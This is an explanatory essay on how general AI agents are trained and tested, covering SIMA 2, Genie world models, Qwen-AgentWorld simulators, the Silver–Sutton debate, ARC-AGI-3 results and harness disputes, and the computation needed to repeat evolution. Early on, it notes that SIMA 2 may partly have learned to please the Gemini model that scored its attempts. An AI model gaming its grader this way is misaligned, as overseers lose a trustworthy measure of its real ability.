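SIMA 2 did handle some things that its training games lacked. A person guided it with instructions through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, another unfamiliar game, and it worked out from on-screen text how to clear sludge with a suction tool. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called SIMA 2 an interesting result and noted that earlier attempts to train one system for many games had not succeeded. He was open-minded about its use in robotics but said that the real world is "both harder and easier than video games".

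### Practice with a Gemini teacher

Most video games don't score the things a player might want to practise, such as putting out a campfire. To let SIMA 2 improve in the game ASKA without more human recordings, the team used two other Gemini models. One set a task that seemed achievable from the current state of the game. The other scored a video of SIMA 2's attempt from 0 to 100, where 50 or more counted as success. SIMA 2 then trained on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeated.

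The team first tested the scoring on a fixed set of tasks. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it reached the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for hours. However, the same model provided the rewards and measured the improvement, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned to do what that model scores highly.

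A second experiment is more convincing because it measured progress in the game itself. This time Gemini also chose the tasks, and it focused on SIMA 2's weaker skills, such as using ASKA's unusual crafting menu. A person then instructed the improved agent to work through the game's sequence of technologies. This agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

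The team also tried this method in worlds generated by Genie 3, a neural network. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all of these tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised, such as finding a red mushroom. This is small but direct evidence that practice in one set of generated worlds can help in another. The tasks mostly involved finding the way to something, and Gemini again scored the attempts.

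### Worlds made one frame at a time

A conventional game stores the position of every object and uses written rules to update it. Genie 3 has no such store. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, explain that it creates each image from a description of the world, the earlier images and the user's actions. In symbols, the next observation is

$$\hat{o}_{t+1}=f(c,\;o_{\le t},\;a_{\le t})$$

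where *f* is the network, *c* the description, *o* the observations so far and *a* the actions so far. Suppose the description is "a forest path" and the user turns left. Genie predicts what the camera would now see, shows that image and adds it to the history from which it predicts the next one. It does this 24 times a second. If the user turns back a minute later, the same trees should still be there, so the network has to find them in its history.

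This makes Genie flexible, since nobody has to model a forest in advance. Google DeepMind (2024) had already presented the previous version, Genie 2, as an endless source of worlds for training and evaluating agents. If Genie worked well enough, it would remove the shortage of environments that Ngo worried about.

Genie's weakness is that mistakes accumulate, because each image depends on earlier ones. If each new image had a one in 10,000 chance of changing something important, such as removing a door, a one-minute session of 1,440 images would have an 87% chance of containing no such mistake. That chance would fall to 24% for ten minutes and to less than one in 5,000 for an hour. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which Genie's may not be, but it shows why a world that looks nearly perfect for a minute may be useless for a task that takes several hours.

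Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Its worlds look more realistic and have sound, including characters who talk with the user. Users can change a world while exploring it, for example by typing that it should start to snow. Gemini models interpret these requests and help keep events coherent. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes the ability to explore unlimited realistic environments as a key stepping stone to AGI, and lists the training of agents such as SIMA among future applications.

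In one robotics experiment, a Gemini model broke a task into steps and passed them as captions to Genie 4, which was generating the scene. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始* (2026) reports a demonstration in which Apollo, a humanoid robot, played draughts. Since the robot was simulated too, the demonstration shows that Genie can depict a plan, but not that a real robot could carry it out.

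Several of the limits that Google DeepMind lists matter for training:

| Limit of Genie 4 | Consequence for an agent |
|---|---|
| Objects and details can drift, especially in long sessions or after many edits | If a key may vanish from a drawer, remembering where it is stops being worthwhile |
| Interactions among several independent agents are hard to model | Competition of the kind that produced the hide-and-seek strategies would be unreliable |
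| Text is often legible only if the description supplied it | The agent can't learn to rely on signs, labels or menus |
| A session lasts a few minutes at most | The agent can't practise long projects |

Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans*. But Mynavi News reports that subscribers, who gained access on 18 November, get only about one minute of continuous use, compared with up to three minutes in Genie 3. An XLand game lasted two minutes. For now, Genie 4 offers much richer scenery than XLand but no more time, and SIMA 2 could not build its shelter within that limit.

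The computation is large but not intractable in the strict sense, because it grows in proportion to the amount of practice. To match the 200 billion steps that each XLand agent trained for, Genie 3 would have to generate about 264 years of video, which many copies could do in parallel. Simulating a natural world in full physical detail would take far more computation, but Genie avoids this by generating only the camera's view.

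Accuracy is a more serious concern than cost. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* points out that an agent trained with inaccurate physics may become very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation. OpenAI's box-surfing seekers did this, but their simulator had fixed rules that an engineer could inspect and correct. Genie's physics is learned rather than written in code, so an engineer can't fix an error by finding and editing the faulty line.

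These limits may not last. In heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs*, Genie researchers say world models are about where language models were in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared.

### A simulator made of text

Many digital tasks don't need pictures. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained language models to simulate seven computer environments, including a command line, a search engine and an Android phone. The formula for Genie applies here too, except that each observation is text. If an agent types a command, the simulator predicts what the computer would print. It can also be instructed to simulate a machine with only two gigabytes of free disk space. A large download then finishes, but the installation fails because the disk is full.

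The simulators learned from more than ten million recorded interactions with real environments. The larger one scored 58.7 out of 100 for how well its responses matched real ones, slightly above GPT-5.4's 58.3. Its lowest score was 37.8 on web search, because real search results depend on facts that change constantly.

The team avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They built 1,000 fictional worlds, each with a database of 300 to 500 consistent entries. One world might have a 2029 smartphone market with invented models. The agent had to answer questions about each world by searching a simulated web. It couldn't rely on memory, since nothing about these worlds appears in its training text, and it couldn't mistake the simulator's errors for facts about the real world. The team also set up the simulator to put only part of each answer in its search results, so the agent had to open pages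 and combine what it found.

They then tested a model with 35 billion parameters on real tasks. In WideSearch, an agent fills in tables with information from the web and is scored on each entry. In the other benchmarks, the agent uses ordinary software and online services.

| Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented search worlds | WideSearch | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| Live search engine | WideSearch | 34.0 | 45.6 |
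| Simulated tools, no special instructions | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| Simulated tools with instructions | Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Simulated tools, no special instructions | MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Simulated tools with instructions | MCPMark | 21.5 | 33.8 |
| Simulated personal-assistant tasks | QwenClawBench | 47.9 | 55.0 |

The most surprising result is that agents got better at searching the real web after practising on a simulated one, even though search was the setting where the simulator was least accurate. A simulator therefore doesn't need to get the facts right to train agents to find facts, but it must reward the right way of looking for them.

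However, the comparison with a live search engine covers only the first 60 steps of training, and the two agents' search results differed in how much they revealed. The agent in the invented worlds learned to open more pages per task, from 2.5 to 4.0, because its search results withheld the answers, while the other agent went from 2.5 to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough information. The team could have separated the benefit of simulation from that of withholding answers by hiding parts of the real search results too.

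The special instructions for simulated tools also contained knowledge from real environments. They described the hidden state, such as the contents of a database, behind tasks that strong models had already solved with real tools, and they specified when errors should occur. Without this information, training in the simulator helped little or not at all. The quality of the simulator also mattered, as the QwenClawBench score stayed at 47.8 when the personal-assistant tasks were simulated by Qwen3.6-Plus, which had no training as a simulator.

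Training an agent only to predict the environment also helped. After the team trained an agent to predict a computer's next response, without taking any actions itself, its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. It also got better at predicting the results of its own commands during these tasks, with 78% of its explicit predictions correct, up from 70%. The cellular-automata experiments suggested that prediction builds reusable skills, but here the agent learned to predict an environment much closer to the one where it would work.

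General Intuition, an American startup, hopes to transfer such skills to physical machines. The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) says the company trains on billions of clips of people playing video games and is testing world models as training environments. Its chief executive, de Witte, says in GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models* that transfer to real robots came much faster than expected. He was describing his own company's demonstration in an interview about fundraising, so his claim deserves much less weight than the Qwen Team's measured results. If true, it would also be evidence for learning from human players, since the clips include their actions.

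### Silver, Sutton and the size of the world

Silver and Sutton both want agents that learn from their own experience, but they disagree about where that experience can come from. Both positions grew out of *Reward is enough* (2021), which they wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. The paper proposes that perception, language, planning and the other parts of intelligence can all arise from trying to maximise a reward in a rich environment.

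"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles. To get more of them, the agent might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and even found a company, all without a separate reward for each ability. But this works only if the agent's world contains tides, people and companies. On an empty grid where pebbles appear at random, the same reward would teach it to walk to the nearest pebble. The paper also doesn't guarantee how much experience the agent would need, so it doesn't answer the intractability objection.

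In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argue that AI has nearly used up the best human data. They want agents to learn over months or years and act in the world directly. They also want rewards to come from measurable effects, such as a student's exam results or a patient's heart rate, rather than from a person's opinion of the agent's answer. They describe an earlier "era of simulation" that produced AlphaZero, but whose methods couldn't move from simulation to reality because they were built for closed problems with precisely defined rewards.

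Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is now betting that better simulations can close that gap. Its agents learn in these simulations without human data. If the company is right, an agent that has never seen human text should rediscover much of what people know and then go beyond it. The agent's performance on real tasks should also keep rising as the simulations become richer.

Mathematics gives the bet some support. AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that Silver and Sutton discuss, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated a hundred million more by practising with a program that checks proofs. The checker is a perfect simulator for this purpose, and although its rules are short, mathematicians will never run out of theorems to prove. An agent can discover things in a simulation that nobody put there when people know the rules but not their consequences.

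Most of the world isn't like that. However long an agent spends dropping balls in a Genie world, it can learn only how Genie draws falling balls. If the videos that trained Genie gave no clue to some law of physics, no experiment inside Genie would reveal it. Generated worlds also bring human data back in, since Genie and Qwen-AgentWorld both learned from recordings of a world that people had filmed or built. An agent trained in such a simulator would therefore learn from people indirectly, even if it never read human text.

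Sutton and Javed set out their opposing view in *The Big World Hypothesis and its Ramifications for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that an agent much smaller than its world can't perceive the world's whole state or store the best action for every situation, so it has to rely on approximations and keep changing them.

A small example shows why an agent with little memory should keep learning even if the world's rules stay the same. Suppose the agent can store only one number, its prediction of how bright the next moment will be. It alternates forever between 100 steps in a lit room, where brightness is 1, and 100 in a dark room, where brightness is 0. The best fixed prediction is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If the agent instead moves its prediction halfway towards each new observation, its errors are large only just after it changes rooms, and the average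 squared error falls to about 0.013. Silver published a similar result with Sutton and Anna Koop in a 2007 paper that included an experiment in computer Go.

A larger agent could store both numbers, learn to recognise the rooms and then stop learning. The hypothesis therefore depends on agents remaining small compared with their world. Computers keep growing, but so does the world an agent must deal with, since it contains people and other AI systems that are also learning. A simulator can't remove this difference in size, because it runs on a computer that is itself a small part of the world. Jaeger and colleagues, who distinguish small worlds from large ones, would agree that a simulator must leave things out. But Sutton and Javed draw a different conclusion from this: they doubt that an algorithm could finish learning before it starts work, though not that it could be intelligent.

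The two positions are therefore less opposed than they look. A simulator that leaves out most of the world might still produce an agent that learns quickly, as XLand did with AdA, and the agent could pick up the missing details later. The remaining disagreement is about how much the agent would still have to learn. Suppose researchers train an agent in the best available simulator and put two copies to work in the real world, one that keeps learning and one that doesn't. The big world hypothesis predicts that the fixed copy will fall behind, however good the simulator. If simulation can supply nearly everything, the difference between the copies should shrink as simulators improve.

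SIMA 2's trial in ASKA is a small version of this test, and the result favours Sutton and Javed. After training in ten other environments, the agent succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks in ASKA until it practised there. The Qwen results support the opposite view, since an agent that practised in invented worlds did better on the real web than one trained for the same number of steps with a live search engine. But the WideSearch benchmark has only 200 tasks and doesn't test an agent over months of changing conditions. Neither experiment tests Silver's bet on learning without human data, because both agents began as language models.

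## ARC-AGI-3: unfamiliar games as a test of generality

SIMA 2 had not practised Minecraft before its test, but the language model inside it had been trained on a great deal of text about the game. A stricter test of generality needs games that nobody has written about. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, built 135 such games for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark it released in March 2026. The benchmark uses simple worlds to test systems rather than train them, and follows Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills.

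### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player gets no instructions, so it has to find out what the keys do, which shapes matter and what counts as winning.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game called cd82, in which one key rotates a container and another pours paint. The player must notice a picture in the top left corner, guess that the aim is to copy it, and work out that the container has to be in the right position before pouring. Every game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. *Schema* (2026) lists 183 levels in the 25 games that anyone can play.

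*ARC-AGI-3* explains how the designers tried to make prior knowledge and luck useless. The games contain no words, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and beings with goals. The designers treated two games as too similar if a program that solved both was at most half as long as two separate programs. They also ran random players for a million steps to check that none completed any level after the first. If a level takes 30 key presses and there are five keys, there are about 10²¹ possible sequences, which is too many to search blindly.

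The Foundation recruited 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games. Ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. On this basis, the Foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games. This doesn't mean that a typical person could finish them all, though six or more people finished many of them. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

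The 110 games that the public can't play are harder than the public ones and share few mechanics with them. The Foundation uses 55 of the 110, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and the other 55 for a competition.

### How the score works

An AI system's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with people:

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Here *a* is the number of actions the system took, and *h* is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. If people need 10 actions and the system needs 100, it scores (10/100)², or 1%. With 20 actions it would score 25%, and with 10 it would score 100%. The cap of 1.15 limits the credit for finding a shortcut that people missed. (The paper's text gives the highest level score as 115%, although the printed formula squares the cap and allows 132%.)

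Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5. Suppose a system matches people on the first two levels, needs twice as many actions on the third and fails the last two. Its score for the game is

$$\frac{1\times1+2\times1+3\times0.25}{1+2+3+4+5}=25\%$$

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 40% here. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

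These rules make very low scores hard to interpret. A model that finished only the first level of every five-level game, using three times as many actions as a human, would score 0.7%. To save money, the Foundation also stops commercial models in its official tests when they reach five times the human number of actions, so the system that needed 100 actions would score 0 there instead of 1%.

The formula counts only actions that affect the game. It doesn't count a model's reasoning between moves, however long, or any of its earlier training. The benchmark therefore measures how much experience of a new game a system needs, but not how much computation.

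### From under 1% to 100% in nine months

| Month in 2026 | Model | Foundation's standard setting | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
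| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Opus 4.6 was the best of four leading models at the launch. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores that the Foundation announced on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%.

The models failed in the spring partly because they didn't connect their observations. The Foundation studied 160 recorded runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 knew by its fourth move in cd82 how to rotate the container and by its sixth how to pour the paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container and then use the paint to copy the picture. The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 took a game about key combinations for Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks, and made no progress. Knowledge from human text was a handicap here, because a loose resemblance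 on the screen led the model to adopt a whole theory of how to play.

By July the reasoning had improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five public games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human standard. Opus 5 translated puzzles into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

GPT-6 Astra went further, inventing a compact shorthand for its notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates, which way the player faced and that it was carrying nothing. Another listed which coloured mechanisms to extend or retract, in what order and by how much.

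With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model had inferred a game's mechanics, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. The Foundation had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve. Astra's action counts exclude all its training before the first move, so they aren't directly comparable to the millions of games AlphaZero needed, which include all of its training.

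### What the adapter changes

In the Foundation's standard setting, the model carries only its saved notes from one move to the next and loses any reasoning left out of them. The adapter uses two features of OpenAI's service. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, called compaction, condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using its earlier work.

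The Foundation ran GPT-6 Astra both ways at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setting | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% no matter how little it reasoned before each move. Since the same model could work out nearly all the games when it kept its reasoning, most of its failures in the standard setting must have come from losing track of what it had worked out. The adapter also saved computation, reducing token use by 49% on the games Astra solved in both settings.

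OpenAI had already challenged the Foundation's score for its previous model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol overtakes Opus 5 when run on the latest version of OpenAI's API with two additional settings. In response, Chollet ruled out any harness (the software around a model) that was built for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, but he accepted general settings available to every customer.

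The disagreement became more public in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.9% score. The headline is misleading because the harness, or adapter, contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model remember its own thoughts. People in the Foundation's tests could remember their own thoughts too, so using the adapter gives a fairer comparison with humans. The standard setting is better for comparing companies' models under identical conditions, and the Foundation still thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in that setting. The Foundation does not regard Astra as AGI, and it had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

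Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The Foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. The model therefore cost around 20 times as much as a person, which is far from intractable.

### Practice on similar games

Part of the improvement may have come from practice. The designers already suspected this of the two earlier ARC benchmarks, which used static puzzles. A company can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the solutions. The designers noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle written as numbers, correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt had not mentioned that the numbers stood for colours.

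Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and it has not explained the model's improvement. The best evidence on whether practice contributed comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. But on ARC-AGI-3 it was well ahead of Anthropic's Fable models, which scored about 20%. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was also far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

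In one Witness game that used common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote down the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern fits training on data from the same genre of game, but that the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used.

The scoring may explain some of the difference. ARC-AGI-3 squares efficiency and gives most weight to late levels, so a moderate improvement in play can produce a large jump in the score. The scoring wouldn't explain why a stronger model did worse than its predecessor on an unfamiliar combination of rules, although one game is weak evidence. If Ning's suspicion is right, Opus 5 resembles the XLand agents, which could play a wide range of games of the kinds they had practised but were inconsistent on other kinds.

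### Help from hand-built software

People can also prepare a system for the games by building a harness around it. Before the launch, the Foundation had researchers build harnesses for three public games and then tried them on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University let the model run Python code to search and process its record of earlier moves. On a variant of TR87, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it, but on BP35 it scored 0% both with and without it.

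Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with, so the harness worked on one unfamiliar game and failed on another. This shows that the harness's help was unreliable, but not that it was limited to games its builders knew. *ARC-AGI-3* nonetheless presents these results as clear evidence that success with a harness on known games does not carry over to new ones.

The designers also concluded that reading the grid was not the limiting factor for the models, since a model with the right harness could solve a game from the same input. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception matters more than planning. The TR87 result can't settle this, because a harness that lets a model analyse past grids with code may help it perceive them as well as remember them.

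In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, presented a harness that has the model write the rules of each game as a program. The model first decides which patches of colour are objects and what properties they have. It then writes code to predict what each action will do, compares the predictions with what has happened in the game, and corrects the code when they differ. Once the program is reliable, the model can use it to plan without using up actions in the game.

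AlphaZero's designers had to give it a perfect simulator, whereas this harness has a language model write one during the game. With Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored 98.98% on the public games. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it scored 95.35%, compared with 13.33% for the model alone. Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun the games where the harness did worse, and kept the better result. The public games are also the easier ones. Even so, the gap between the scores with and without the harness is so large that the spring and summer models must have been much more capable than their official scores suggested.

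The Foundation's competition allows systems built specially for ARC-AGI-3, but limits their computation. Entries play hidden games without internet access, on one graphics processor and within nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. Tufa Labs won in December with 72.56%, as Faisal reports. The runner-up finished 1.40 points behind, among 4,923 teams, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which requires a score of 100%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*.

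The winners designed their systems for this kind of game, so their scores are weak evidence of generality but better evidence about how much computation these games require. Blind search would be infeasible on most levels, yet a system running on a single processor earned nearly three quarters of the available credit.

### Togelius's argument about unseen games

Games researcher Julian Togelius and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that AI still can't learn new games as people do. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* gives their reasons. Agents trained by reinforcement learning become experts in the exact situations they practised, and a change of colours or positions on the screen can make them useless. Planning programs like those used for chess are more general, but they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models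 have learned from text instead of from sequences of game states and actions. When they succeed at a game, it is often because someone has built software around them for that game.

The paper concludes that a language model faces "almost certain failure" in a game it hasn't seen before, as quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. Togelius said of the models' results on an updated game benchmark, "They absolutely suck. All of them," in an NYU Tandon interview, *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*

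That was a fair description of ARC-AGI-3 in March, but given the later scores, it no longer holds as a general claim. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on games it had never seen, with no software made for those games. The paper's explanation, that language models lack ways to build up knowledge over a long interaction, is also out of date. Retained reasoning now provides one, at least for games of this length. The lack of a simulator is also less of an obstacle if a model can write its own.

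The criticism of reinforcement learning on a single game still stands. All the models in the monthly table learned from human text first, so their success doesn't show that training only in games works. The closest thing to a counterexample is a small network from Tufa Labs that won a preview competition in 2025 but scored only 12.58% on three hidden games. It used reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture, and relied mainly on trying as many actions as possible to find a winning combination.

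Togelius and colleagues also infer that an AI that can't handle a new video game is unlikely to cope with the real world. But in July 2026, Alberto pointed out in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that a model scoring 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 had carried out the later stages of another model's training by itself. Togelius and colleagues describe programming as a kind of game, with clear rules and quick feedback, that models have practised extensively. This explains how a model can be good at programming and bad at new games, but it also means that failure at new games is a poor guide to which kinds of work a model can do.

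Their proposed test is much harder than ARC-AGI-3. A system would have to play any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without training on them and with no more playing time than a person needs, perhaps tens of hours. *AI GameStore* (2026) similarly proposes sampling from all the games that people design for one another and giving the machine as much playing time as a typical person. Legg and Hutter's measure, by contrast, includes countless games that nobody would make or enjoy.

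A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is weak evidence that a system would pass Togelius's test. The Foundation says that its games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. The games are also turn-based, and people usually finish or give up within minutes. Many commercial games run in real time, and some have no single definition of success. Popular Science cites Red Dead Redemption, a western whose missions have clear endings but whose larger aim is to live as a morally troubled outlaw. The Foundation plans to launch its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. That benchmark will test whether systems can invent new ideas, so it is unlikely to show how well they learn long commercial games.

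## The computation needed to repeat evolution

The models that did well on ARC-AGI-3 had all learned from human text. Biological evolution is the only process known to have produced general intelligence without human text. It started from simple rules, since the basic laws of physics fit on a few pages. If an undirected process could produce human beings from those laws, perhaps a computer could do the same in a simulation. The objection is that the simulation would take more computation than anyone could supply.

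In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) distinguish two arguments based on evolution. The first is that building intelligence can't be extremely hard if blind evolution produced it, so engineers will probably succeed by their own methods. This argument includes no estimate of the computation needed and relies on optimism about engineers. The second is that engineers could run an artificial version of evolution once computers are fast enough. This argument requires an estimate of how much computation evolution used.

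### Counting neurons and worms

Shulman and Bostrom count only the period since nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago, because engineers don't have to reinvent the chemistry of cells. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10⁵, insects have 10²⁴ neurons in total. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. Humans add little to this, since the human population before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons.

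The cost of simulating a neuron depends on the detail. The crudest models need about one operation per second for each neuron, a simple model of a single neuron needs about 1,000, and the most detailed need about 10¹⁰. To fit a billion years into one year, the computer must also run a billion times faster than life. The required speed, in operations per second, is therefore between

$$10^{25}\times1\times10^{9}=10^{34}\quad\text{and}\quad10^{25}\times10^{10}\times10^{9}=10^{44}$$

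Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, but the lower end calculated from their inputs is about 10³⁴. Over a year, the corrected range comes to between 3 × 10⁴¹ and 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used a different method and reached a figure similar to the lower one. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would change the economy as a whole. Cotra assumed the typical animal in our ancestry was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm.

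| Quantity | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Time since the first neurons | 600 million years, or about 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Animals alive at any moment | 10²¹ |
| Computation by each animal | 10⁴ FLOP per second |
| Computation by all animals together | 10²⁵ FLOP per second |
| Total over the whole period | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

Cotra calls this total the evolution anchor. The seven billion people alive when Cotra wrote would add about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, almost as much as the worms, but the human population has been that large for only a tiny fraction of evolutionary time.

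The number of animals affects the total less than the computation needed to simulate each neuron. Cotra allows roughly 33 operations per second for each of a nematode's 300 or so neurons. At that rate, Shulman and Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ neurons would raise the total to about 3 × 10⁴² FLOP, only about 30 times Cotra's figure. Switching between the crudest and the most detailed model of a neuron changes the total by a factor of ten billion.

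### The gap today

The largest known training run is that of Grok 4, a model that xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. The evolution anchor is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{10^{41}}{5\times10^{26}}=2\times10^{14}$$

This is 14.3 orders of magnitude, or between 47 and 48 doublings. On Cotra's figures, the world's animals did as much computation every 50 seconds as xAI used to train Grok 4.

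Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, so the data centre would need about two trillion years, or 150 times the age of the universe, to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

Some company may have finished a larger run without publishing its size. Epoch AI's estimates are also uncertain by a factor of 3 to 30, depending on the model, according to its *AI Models* database. But even a 30-fold error would change the gap by only about 1.5 orders of magnitude.

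The computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold each year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach the evolution anchor in a little over 20 years, but the growth can't continue that long because the cost of a run has also been growing, by a factor of 3.5 a year. A run that cost $1 million at the start of that period would cost more than a thousand times the world's present annual output by the end. Growth may slow much sooner. About a third of it since 2018 came from making runs longer, and Epoch AI expects that an end to this trend could slow growth after 2027. With a fixed budget, and chips improving as fast as they have since 2023, reaching the anchor would take more than 80 years.

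Repeating evolution neuron by neuron is therefore infeasible for the foreseeable future. That doesn't make it intractable in the strict sense, because 10⁴¹ is a fixed amount of computation. The estimates don't show how that amount would grow if we wanted a more intelligent result.

### The missing environment

Neither total includes the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Evolution took place in the real physical world, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, but a simulator has to compute the physics.

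Simulating every molecule is infeasible. A gram of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules, and molecular simulations usually advance about 10⁻¹⁵ seconds per step. Even with only one operation per molecule per step, 10⁴¹ FLOP would cover less than an hour of simulated time for that gram.

A world with the detail of a video game would need much less computation. Suppose the simulator uses 10²⁵ operations per second for the world, the same as for the brains. That is about 2 × 10¹⁰ for each square metre of the Earth's surface, or the equivalent of one ordinary gaming graphics card for an area about 20 metres across. This might be enough for large animals. But each square metre would also contain two million worms, which leaves 10,000 operations per second for each worm's surroundings. If each worm's surroundings needed 10¹⁰ instead, the total would rise from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

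Whether the worms need such detail depends on how it contributed to evolution. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best world for evolving intelligence would copy nature as closely as possible. They suggest an artificial world that rewards abstract reasoning more than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Programs that prove theorems already work in worlds that take almost no computation to run, and learned simulators such as Genie are another substitute that needs little computation. But such worlds may leave out something important, as XLand's worlds left out traps.

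Robots could learn in the real world, which would avoid the computation needed to simulate an environment. But they could learn only in real time, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate that repeating important stages of evolution this way might take millions of years.

### How much of evolution's work was wasted

Cotra didn't expect AI to require as much computation as evolution, and considered several possibilities that required less computation more likely. Cotra gave a probability of about 90% that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough, even with the methods of 2020.

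Repeating evolution in a simulation might take less computation than a full copy of it would, partly because evolution wasn't aiming at intelligence. A larger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so it is of little use to an animal that will probably be eaten young. Much of natural selection acted on other things, such as the arms race between parasites and immune systems. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. The number of animals alive depends on how many the environment can feed, which may be far more than an efficient experiment would need.

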